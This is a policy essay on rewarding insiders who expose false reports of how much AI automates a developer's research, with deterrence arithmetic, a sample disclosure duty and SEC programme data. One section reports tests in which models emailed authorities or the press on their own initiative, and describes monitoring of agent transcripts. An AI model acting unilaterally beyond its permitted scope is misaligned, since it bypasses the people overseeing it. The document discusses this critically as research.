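# Paying employees to report false AI research automation disclosures

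## Why automation reports are hard to check, and the idea of paying insiders

AI research automation is the share of a developer's AI research and engineering that AI systems do, or how much they speed up that work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to write code, run experiments and, to some extent, decide which experiments are worth running. Only the companies can see how far this has gone, so governments and the public depend on self-reports, which are developers' own statements to regulators or the public.

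A company's self-report may be false. One way to find out is through a paid-reporting scheme, in which a government pays people inside the company who show that it broke a rule. The United States already does this for fraud against the government and for securities fraud. The usual alternative is an audit, in which a regulator or an outside examiner inspects a developer's records and systems. Audits take staff and access that a regulator may lack, so it matters whether paid reporting could replace them or would only make them cheaper.

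### What the figure is for, and why a developer might falsify it

One reason to want the figure is that it could give earlier warning of danger. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that automated research could bring dangers sooner and leave fewer humans watching the work. In their most worrying scenario, jumps in capability as large as the one Anthropic's Claude Mythos model made in cybersecurity would come every week or every day. They list what a government would want to know about each company: how its human research staff and its use of AI change over time, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how often people review or step into each type of task. US law requires companies to disclose almost none of this. The federal government proposed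 a standing reporting rule for frontier developers in September 2024 but never finalised it, and what developers now publish about their own automation is voluntary.

Outsiders can't currently work out how much of a company's AI research is automated from the visible pace of progress. Fist and colleagues point out that Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. They add that even full automation might only keep the existing trend going, because computing power could run short or each unit of research effort could yield less. The same pace of progress is therefore compatible with either a low or a high share of automation, so a regulator who doubts a company's number has little outside evidence to check it against.

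A company would understate how much of its research is automated mainly to avoid rules. Fist and colleagues suggest that the government set thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and give companies that pass one incentives to move computing power and talent to other work. A developer close to such a threshold would gain from reporting a lower number, and could gain a lot if its rivals stayed below the threshold or also lied.

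A developer that is raising money may want to overstate automation so that investors believe its models already build their successors. *Understanding the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a law-firm blog post, mentions the chief executive of an e-commerce company who was indicted in April 2025 on charges of deceiving investors about the company's AI technology. That case is very different from one about a frontier developer's research figures, but the temptation is the same. Insiders who expose this kind of lie may already be eligible for a reward. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, pay for original information about financial misconduct. Someone who exposes a figure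 that is too low, in a report that only a safety regulator reads, probably has no such programme. Understatement is therefore the harder case, and a new scheme would mostly exist to catch it.

### The regulator, the developer and the insider

Suppose that ten developers each report to a regulator every quarter what share of their research AI leads. Nine report truthfully. The tenth knows that its share is 40% but reports 15%. Ten of its employees know the true figure.

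The regulator can punish, but it sees only ten numbers and cannot tell which one is false. The developer knows the truth, chooses what to report, and controls the pay and prospects of everyone who could contradict it. The ten employees are insiders, meaning current or former employees or contractors who can know whether a self-report is true. They cannot punish anyone, and without payment they have little to gain by speaking. They also face a personal cost, which is everything an insider expects to lose by reporting, including job, equity, career and friends. The equity alone can be worth a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press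 coverage, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

An auditor has to get access, learn how the company records its work, and reconstruct a figure that the company may have deliberately obscured. An insider has already done all of this in the ordinary course of the job. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblower law as a cheap "information-gathering authority", and a separate LawAI post observes that often only the people who helped build a model know enough to identify its risks. Because the insider already has the information, the reward has to outweigh what they stand to lose by reporting, rather than fund an investigation. If the government pays rewards only out of collected fines, it pays nothing in quarters when there is nothing to report.

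The weakness of the arrangement is that the developer decides who knows a report is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways of checking what states and companies declare about their large-scale use of AI chips, including security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and whistleblower programmes. It rates whistleblower programmes as simple, precedented and ready to use, whereas much of the hardware still needs research. It also describes their effectiveness as unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. In the example, a developer that can reduce the number of employees who know from ten to three, all with large equity stakes, is much safer from exposure without having to alter any records. It is less clear whether the developer can do this while hundreds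 of researchers work alongside the same AI systems every day. A share of 40% is harder to hide from staff than a single forged test result, although most of them would see only the part that involves their own work.

### When a false report does not pay

Let *G* be the developer's gain from a false report. Let *S* be the sanction, the fine or other sum that the developer pays for it, and let *p* be the probability that the regulator uncovers the falsehood and imposes the sanction. A developer that cares only about money has no reason to lie when

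*p* × *S* > *G*.

The chance of detection, *p*, times the sanction must exceed the gain, *G*. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, state this more loosely, recommending sanctions high enough to offset the expected gain from breaking the law. Because detection is never certain, a sanction equal to the gain is too small; it has to exceed *G* divided by *p*.

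Some invented numbers show where tips come in. Say that the false 15% is worth $100 million to the developer and that the sanction is $400 million. Then *p* must be above 25%. If the regulator has only random audits, and an audit always finds the truth, it must audit more than a quarter of all reports, or upwards of ten of the forty that arrive each year. Now let *t* be the probability that at least one insider sends a tip (information about a suspected violation) good enough to prove the case, and let *a* be the base audit rate, the chance that the regulator audits a self-report when no tip has come in. The falsehood comes out either through a tip or, failing that, through an audit:

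*p* = *t* + (1 − *t*) × *a*.

With *t* at 20%, the regulator needs a base audit rate of only a little over 6%, which is two or three audits a year. With *t* above 25%, it needs none in theory. Whether paying insiders can replace audits or only make them cheaper therefore depends largely on *t*, which nobody knows for AI developers. It should rise with the money on offer and fall with the personal harm from reporting.

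Two features of the condition limit what paying insiders can achieve. The first is that *p* cannot exceed 1. If the law caps the sanction below the gain from a false report, even generous payments won't deter the developer, because it still benefits when every insider talks and the regulator wins every case. This is a concern for AI because, as Beri and Baker argue, a firm or even a state could benefit enormously from breaking any rule that holds back its development work.

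The other is that honest developers may be punished by mistake. If the regulator wrongly sanctions a truthful developer with probability *f*, then honesty has an expected cost as well, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*) × *S* > *G*.

Penalties deter lying only to the extent that a company that lies is more likely to be punished than an honest one. Beri and Baker, drawing on a model by the economist Yehonatan Givati, make the same point about false tips. If false tips succeed often enough, a firm will expect a fine whatever it does and may as well take the gain from lying. More tips help only as long as the regulator can tell true ones from false ones.

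### Three ways to pay

Under an award program, the insider gives an agency a tip, the agency investigates and imposes the sanction, and the insider receives a percentage of the money collected. The SEC and the CFTC both pay between 10 and 30%.

In a qui tam suit, the insider, known as the relator, sues the company on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. The best-known statute for such suits is the False Claims Act. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) explains that the Act punishes false claims for payment to the federal government. A false automation report would usually fall outside the Act, so Congress would usually have to create a new right to sue.

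The government sets a fixed payment in advance, and the amount does not grow with the sanction, so it can be used even where fines are small or slow to collect. The closest suggestion for AI is really a prize. *AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests about $100,000 a year for someone in the field who has made a personal sacrifice to keep their integrity.

### Who has proposed awards for AI staff

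Early writing on AI whistleblowers was mostly about protecting them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the idea to a white paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, in which Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin suggested studying whether whistleblower protections could help prevent the misuse of AI. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposed that a regulator approve frontier models before their release, also recommended stronger whistleblower protections. Wilson and colleagues listed seven requirements for an ideal statute, which did not include paying whistleblowers.

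The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, takes the same approach to AI safety. It would forbid retaliation (an employer harming, or threatening to harm, someone who reports) but would not pay whistleblowers. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in awards, points out the omission and calls such rewards central to the success of the government's existing programmes. The bill is still pending. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

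Awards have progressed furthest in export control. In April 2025 Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which targets the smuggling of restricted AI chips to China. The bill would pay people whose original information leads to a penalty 10 to 30% of the collected fines, from a fund filled by those fines (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Issue Brief* traces the design to the SEC's programme. By June 2026 the bill had passed the Senate and was waiting in the House (whistleblower.law, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap*, 2026).

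Smuggled chips are easier to investigate than automation figures in one respect, because an outsider can get hold of a chip and take it apart. An article in Lawfare recounts how the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei chip appeared to come from a factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. TSMC then reported the violation to the US authorities, though millions of chips had already shipped. A developer's figure of 15% gives outsiders no physical object to examine, so the argument for paying insiders is stronger for automation reports than for chip smuggling, where Congress has come closest to adopting the idea.

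Beri and Baker make the broadest proposal, a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would pay informants a share of the sanction for reporting breaches of domestic AI regulation, chip export controls, or future international agreements on AI. They knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, a more theoretical one by Henry Wu from 2025. A false automation report would fall under domestic regulation if the law required such reports, but Beri and Baker do not discuss that case. No published proposal appears to offer awards specifically for exposing false reports of AI research automation.

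The closest match to such a duty is in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026 for a different purpose. It would require developers to report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Because the requirement depends on what a model can do, a developer could comply without stating what share of its research AI leads. Fist and colleagues want the automation metrics made public but recommend against legally requiring their disclosure, and would reserve mandates for information about risk management. Under that approach, the developer in the example could publish its misleading 15% figure without breaking any reporting rule. With no sanction, there would be no money from which to pay the ten employees a percentage.

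## Writing a reporting duty that an insider can show was broken

An employee can prove that a report is false only if the report has a definite meaning. The automation figures developers publish today often lack one. Each depends on a definition the developer chose, and some also depend on ratings that nobody outside the company has seen. Anyone drafting a legal reporting duty can learn from which parts of these figures are clearly defined and which are not.

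### The figures that developers publish

The invented 15% and 40% in the running example resemble a real figure. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index behind the figure uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records, and it acknowledges that its own models did the rating.

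The file of ratings could prove the 26% false. If it showed 40% of the work at AL4, anyone who held it could show that the published number was wrong, whereas an engineer who only thinks the rating model was too strict could not. Such disagreement could change the result a lot, because Anthropic places more than 90% of its work at AL3 or AL4. At least 64% of the work is therefore one level below the one counted in the headline figure, and moving a quarter of it up a level would raise that figure from 26% to 42%. Honest people can differ on where close direction ends and supervision begins, or on whether a small bug fix should weigh as much as a month-long experiment. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, but as of early November 2026 there seems to be no second edition and no outside check of the 26% itself.

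Shares of code are easier to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A company's version-control system logs every change to its code, so an insider with access can recount the share if the log marks which changes came from AI. The result still depends on how the share is defined. The Decoder reports that the leadership's estimate is over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Google put AI's share of its code at about a quarter, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. Google's engineers had published a figure of 50% in June 2024, but they divided the characters programmers accepted from autocomplete by the total of those characters and the ones typed by hand.

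The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, lists reasons why a large rise in Anthropic's code output might not mean an equal rise in useful research. AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also speed people up more than twentyfold on low-stakes code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5 to 20% as much as normal code. A developer could therefore report its code share accurately and still give a regulator the wrong idea of how much research AI does.

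OpenAI's main claim is much harder to disprove. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result, as Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one such task in fifty would arguably meet it.

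The supporting numbers are easier to check. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, a figure an insider could check against logs. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours making no progress presumably still adds a workday. To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. An insider could best disprove the claim with an internal document showing that OpenAI set a pass mark and missed it. Without one, a researcher who finds the agents useless on longer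 projects can offer only an opinion.

Outsiders have closely checked one other claim, about how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which is reached when AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already, though it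 agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

An employee almost certainly could not have shown in August that "not yet by a factor of 2" was false. After eleven weeks of access to internal data, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while staff in informal Slack polls put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. But an employee could have shown that the public report left out a doubt that the private one contained.

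### Counts, ratings, forecasts and omissions

A count is a number that two people would both get from the same records, such as merged lines of code, agent-hours or dollars spent on computing. Counts are the best material for a tip because the insider needs to supply only the record and the published number, and the regulator can compare them with little technical judgement.

Deciding that AI "led" a task or that research is 1.9 times as fast takes judgement. An insider usually can't prove such a rating wrong, but can sometimes prove that the developer didn't believe it. US securities law makes the same distinction. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. The speaker can be liable if they did not hold the opinion, if it contained a false fact, or if leaving out facts about its basis made it misleading.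 A useful tip about an automation report would therefore show that the company replaced an internal rating of 40% with 15% just before filing, while a tip saying only that the insider would have rated it higher is of little use. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey, such as its sample size and framing. That criticism is serious, but it concerns weak evidence, which should not lead to a fine.

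Forecasts are even harder to contradict. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but missing that date would not by itself show that it lied. Again, a tip can only show that the company was insincere, for example by revealing an internal plan with a very different date. I would leave forecasts out of a paid-reporting scheme because they would attract many tips but support few cases.

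Omissions may be the most useful to a dishonest developer. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a report that covers only released models can leave out the systems that do the most research. Such gaps can also arise without bad intent. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. An omission breaks a rule only when the rule lists what the report must contain. The Supreme Court took a similar view of securities fraud in *Macquarie* (2024), holding that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, although a half-truth can. A well-drafted duty therefore makes an omission about as easy to check as a count, because a required item is either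 in the report or missing.

### A sample duty, and a developer that changes the definition

For the ten developers of the running example, a duty built mostly from counts could read as follows.

1. Each quarter the developer reports the percentage of its research work items that AI led.
2. A work item is any research or engineering task that the developer's tracking system shows as finished in that quarter, whether a person or an AI system did it. Work that involves unreleased models counts.
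3. AI led an item if AI systems wrote at least 90% of the final code and text, and people made no more than two corrections between assigning the task and accepting the result.
4. After the quarter ends, the regulator draws 1,000 items at random from the full list. The developer rates them and reports the result.
5. For five years the developer keeps the full list, the rating of every sampled item, the rating instructions, a copy of any model that did the rating, and every other estimate of the same share that reached an executive or director.
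6. A developer that changes its tracking system, its rating model or any definition reports the figure under both the old and the new method for four quarters.
7. A named executive signs that the figure follows this method, and attaches any internal estimate that differs from it by more than five percentage points.

The random sample keeps the work manageable and adds little error. If AI led 40% of the items, the share in a sample of 1,000 items would have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. An honest developer would miss the true share by more than five points in roughly one of every 800 reports. With ten developers reporting quarterly, that would happen about once in twenty years. A report of 15% would be about sixteen standard errors below the true share, too far for chance to explain.

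Clause 3 is crude because it counts an item as led by AI even if a senior researcher spent a week deciding that it was worth doing, and it counts a trivial script as much as a new training method. Epoch AI's AL4 comes closer to what a government wants to know, but two strangers with the same logs might disagree about whether a human "supervised" or "closely directed" the work. They would usually agree on whether people made more than two corrections, so the duty uses that less meaningful test to let an insider prove a violation.

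Now suppose that the dishonest developer prefers not to falsify anything. Last quarter it reported 38%. This quarter the same method would give 40%, so the developer decides that AI leads a task only if the AI also chose the task, and reports 15%. If the law required only "the share of research that AI leads", all ten insiders would know that the number was misleading, but none could prove that it was false. They would have evidence of a motive, but could only argue about what "leads" means. Under clause 6, the developer must report both 40% and 15%. If it reports only 15%, it has left out a required number, and anyone who has seen the other calculation can prove the violation with a single document.

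A cleverer developer would change the items rather than the definition. Suppose it finished 100,000 items, of which AI led 40,000. If it bundles those 40,000 into about 10,600 larger "projects" and leaves the human items as they were, AI's share falls to 15% without any false ratings. The stored lists would show the total dropping from 100,000 to about 70,600, and clause 6 covers changes to the tracking system. Bundling a little more each quarter would be harder to spot. Staff who manage the tracking system would probably notice first, so the law should make clear that their evidence qualifies for an award.

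The rating model poses a similar problem. A developer that uses its own models as raters will want to replace them every few months, and a new model may be stricter or more lenient than the last. Part of any change in the index would then come from the rater. If the developer has kept the old rater, it can measure that part with little extra work by running both raters on the same 1,000 items.

A regulator could also require figures that are harder to dispute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes metrics that include the capital share of research spending (the portion spent on things like computing power rather than wages) and how researchers divide their time. Spending figures come from accounts that a company already has to keep for other reasons. They also change with chip prices and salaries, so they would work better as a check on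 the reported share than as a replacement for it. If a developer's spending on computing for AI agents tripled while its reported share stayed at 15%, the regulator would have reason to ask why.

### What present law punishes

No present law requires a developer to report a share like this. Several laws do punish false statements that might contain one.

| Law | False statements that it covers | Maximum penalty |
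|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | False statements in the safety reporting that the Act requires | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
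| US securities law | Materially false or misleading statements to investors, made knowingly or recklessly | Criminal fines of up to $25 million for a company, plus civil penalties and repayment of gains |
| US false-statements statute | Knowing and wilful falsehoods to a federal agency on a material matter | Five years in prison for most offences; for a company, $500,000 or twice the gain |

SB 53 comes closest to covering this subject. It requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The type of document and the frequency are right, but the law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer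 could argue that an estimate of the share of research its AI leads is not a statement about such a risk. SB 53 also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect an estimate like "not yet by a factor of 2".

The penalty is far too small to deter a developer with a lot at stake. In the running example, a false report is worth $100 million. If the regulator caught four false quarterly reports, fines of $1 million per violation would total at most $4 million. The RAISE Act's higher cap for repeat violations barely changes this. An award set as a percentage of such fines would also be small compared with the equity an insider may lose, so a state that wanted to pay for tips under these laws would have to raise the penalties or fund the awards another way.

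European fines are about the right size to deter lying. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, so a lie worth €100 million would lose money on average once the chance of detection passed one in six. But the Commission must first ask for the information, and a developer that uses a model only inside its own laboratory may fall outside the rules for models on the EU market. Insiders could help with the first problem by telling the Commission what to ask for.

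Securities law matters more as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic planned a public share sale for November 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Securities law does little about an understated safety filing, but a listed company has to keep what it tells investors consistent with what it tells regulators. A developer that hints to investors that AI does 40% of its research, while reporting 15% to a safety regulator, gives the regulator a reason to investigate before any insider comes forward.

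A new duty would therefore need its own definition and its own penalty, preferably a fine set as a share of the developer's turnover. OpenAI writes that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, but it does not propose a definition or a fine.

### Who would know that the figure is false

Engineers are the largest group of potential informants, but individually they have the weakest evidence because each knows only how much AI does in their own team. An engineer whose agents lead 80% of the work may suspect that a company-wide figure of 15% is false, but other teams may be slower to adopt AI. Personal impressions are also unreliable. Anthropic's staff felt about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated the company's overall acceleration at about two times, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus on how much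 of the speed-up came from AI. Engineers can more easily prove narrower facts, such as an instruction to bundle tasks or to leave an unreleased model out of the records.

The few data scientists and managers who run the ratings, see the raw result and prepare the filing can prove almost everything the regulator needs. One of them could do it with two files, one showing the internal figure of 40% and the other the reported 15%. Executives also know why the number changed, which matters where the law requires proof of intent. But they tend to hold the most equity and may be liable themselves, so a scheme that relied on them would receive few reports.

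A developer that cuts this group from ten people to three, for example by showing everyone else only their own team's result, makes a tip much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the true figure has a 3% chance of sending a good tip, independently of the others. With *k* such people, the chance of at least one tip is

*t* = 1 − (1 − 0.03)^*k*.

With ten people, *t* is about 26%, which is just enough to deter the lie without audits if the sanction is $400 million. With three people, *t* is only about 9%, and the regulator would need a base audit rate of about 18%, or a little over seven audits a year among the forty reports. The real chances are surely not independent, since colleagues talk and one person's courage or fear can spread.

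The developer's other defence is to leave nothing for an insider to copy. Managers can agree on a number in a meeting, set Slack to delete messages after a month, or run the calculation through lawyers and claim that the results are privileged. The developer can even avoid calculating the true share. Clause 5 of the sample duty therefore matters as much as the definition. If the law requires the ratings and the full list to exist, their absence is itself a violation, and an ordinary engineer or database administrator may be able to prove it without seeing the true figure.

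Governments can also enlarge the group of eligible informants. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators would know a great deal and have no equity to lose, but whether they could send a tip depends on the contracts they sign. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well justify keeping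 the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator. The law could make embedded evaluators eligible informants and void any contract that stops them from reporting in confidence.

### When AI systems do the work

The automation that the developer has to report may itself reduce the number of witnesses. If AI does 15% of the research, people still do most of it and see what happens. At 90%, a much smaller staff could supervise a very large number of agents, and there might be nobody who understands the research as a whole. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reached a human each week.

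On the other hand, agents leave much better records than people do, because an agent's work usually produces a transcript of each step and a researcher's thinking produces no log. The true share might therefore become easier to calculate as automation advances, even though fewer people could calculate it. The crucial witnesses would then be the people with access to the logs, and a developer could probably keep that group very small.

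One proposed answer is for the AI systems to report misconduct themselves, and models have already done something like this in tests. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes emailed the authorities or the press when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to tools and an instruction to act boldly. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged a range of misconduct scenarios and found that how often models reported the misconduct varied widely between model families. Models reported substantially more often when a prompt nudged them to act morally, and less often when their tasks were more complex.

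These results are a weak basis for enforcement. If a line in the prompt can change how often a model reports, the developer, which writes the prompts and trains the model, can make sure it stays silent. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the model's judgement isn't good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. This caution has some merit, because thousands of agents that each saw a fragment of the evidence could send a regulator thousands of mistaken tips in a day. An award also wouldn't motivate a model that has no use for money.

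A more workable version would have the regulator ask the questions. The law could require a developer to let an AI system chosen by the regulator read the stored transcripts and re-rate the 1,000 sampled items, with only the resulting percentage shared outside the company. This would protect trade secrets and cost little per report. However, a developer that had removed transcripts beforehand could pass such an audit. An engineer who noticed the missing transcripts could still report them for a reward.

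## What the SEC's award programme shows

The closest existing model for paying AI insiders is the SEC's award programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and which opened in 2011. It covers false statements in company accounts, among other violations. By September 2026 the SEC had awarded roughly $2.4 billion to more than 500 people, and economists had studied whether the programme makes companies more honest.

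### From tip to payment

Suppose an accountant at a listed company knows it has inflated its revenue. To qualify for an award under the rules in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), she must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC asks her about the matter. She must also supply original information, which means something she knows first-hand or has worked out herself. She can stay anonymous only if a lawyer represents her, and she must identify herself to the SEC before it pays her. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids her employer from using a confidentiality agreement to block her report.

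The SEC alone decides whether to investigate. If it declines, the accountant can't sue in its place, as a relator could. If the SEC wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice on its website and she has 90 days to claim an award. If several informants succeed, they share the 10 to 30%. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes a former surgeon who reported a kickback scheme at the Brazilian unit of Zimmer Biomet, a medical-devices company. The SEC imposed a $30 million penalty and the surgeon received $4.5 million, or 15%.

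The SEC usually pays the maximum percentage on small awards. Since December 2020 it has presumed an award of 30% when it expects that to be no more than $5 million and the informant has done nothing wrong. For larger awards, the percentage rises with the importance of the information and the informant's help, and falls if they took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. The SEC cut eight awards for delay in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. A similar penalty for delay would matter for AI staff, who might otherwise wait for their equity to vest before reporting a false figure.

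The SEC pays awards from its Investor Protection Fund, which it finances with monetary sanctions from violators, so Congress doesn't have to vote the money each year. The fund held about $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025. But whistleblowers can still go unpaid if the company doesn't pay its sanctions. In September 2025, the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid no award because it had not yet collected any sanctions.

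It usually takes years to get from a tip to a payment. The SEC (2026) says that fraud cases often need two years or more to produce results, and the claim, the decision on it and the collection of the money come after that. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded only about $60 million but paid out $170 million, because it was still paying earlier awards. The delay is a bigger problem for an insider, who may have no salary in the meantime, than for the regulator, which can use the information from the day the tip arrives.

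### The record, and the fall in 2025

The programme started slowly. According to figures in *Going Dark(er)* (2023), by Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, the SEC had paid 22 people by its 2015 report and made awards to 106 by its 2020 report. It then made awards to another 108 in a single year. The table shows the five fiscal years since, each ending in September, and combines SEC figures with those in Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026).

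| Fiscal year | Tips received | Total awarded | People | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,300 | $229 million | 103 (awards) | 760 |
| 2023 | over 18,000 | $600 million | 68 | 784 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | $255 million | 47 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | $60 million | 48 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | $158 million | 65 | 348 |

The same two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's tips in 2025 and over 14,000 in 2024, which makes the total counts look more impressive than they are. Everyone else sent roughly 15,000 tips in 2025 and 11,000 in 2024.

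The SEC's report for 2025 gives no reason for the fall to $60 million. A few very large awards in earlier years explain part of it. One person received $279 million in 2023, as Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex* recounts, and two people shared $98 million in 2024. Without these awards, the totals would still have dropped from about $321 million in 2023 to $157 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025.

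Timing probably explains some of the rest. In fiscal 2025 SEC staff made 82 preliminary recommendations in favour of awards, many of which would have become final only later. The total more than doubled in 2026, although *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from Whistleblower Network News, reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in that quarter. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, blames small awards and overly technical denials. He may be right, but the SEC publishes too little about the claims it rejects for outsiders to tell whether it has become stricter or received weaker claims.

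The drop in enforcement can't explain much of the 2025 fall in awards, because awards follow enforcement by a year or more. It is more likely to reduce future awards. In fiscal 2026 the SEC obtained orders for only $1.095 billion, and a court had deemed $235 million of that satisfied in a separate case (SEC 2026). Even if the SEC collected the remaining $860 million, and every case had come from a tip and earned the maximum 30%, the awards would total $258 million. The real total will presumably be much lower.

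An insider deciding whether to report would also care about how unevenly the SEC distributes the money. Of the 25 people whose awards were public by August 2026, three got nearly 90% of the $88 million awarded, and 14 got less than $500,000 each. The average was about $3.5 million, well above the 2025 average of $1.25 million, although Wang's headline that month was about a record low in average size. By the end of the year the average had fallen to about $2.4 million, not much more than the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI in 2024.

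### Do tips help regulators catch more?

Neither the number of tips nor the money awarded shows how many violations the programme uncovers. A person can earn an award by helping with an investigation the SEC has already opened. Until 2021 the SEC reported what proportion of awards went to people whose tips had started a new investigation. Platt found that the SEC left this figure out of its 2022 report, and the 2025 report doesn't include it either.

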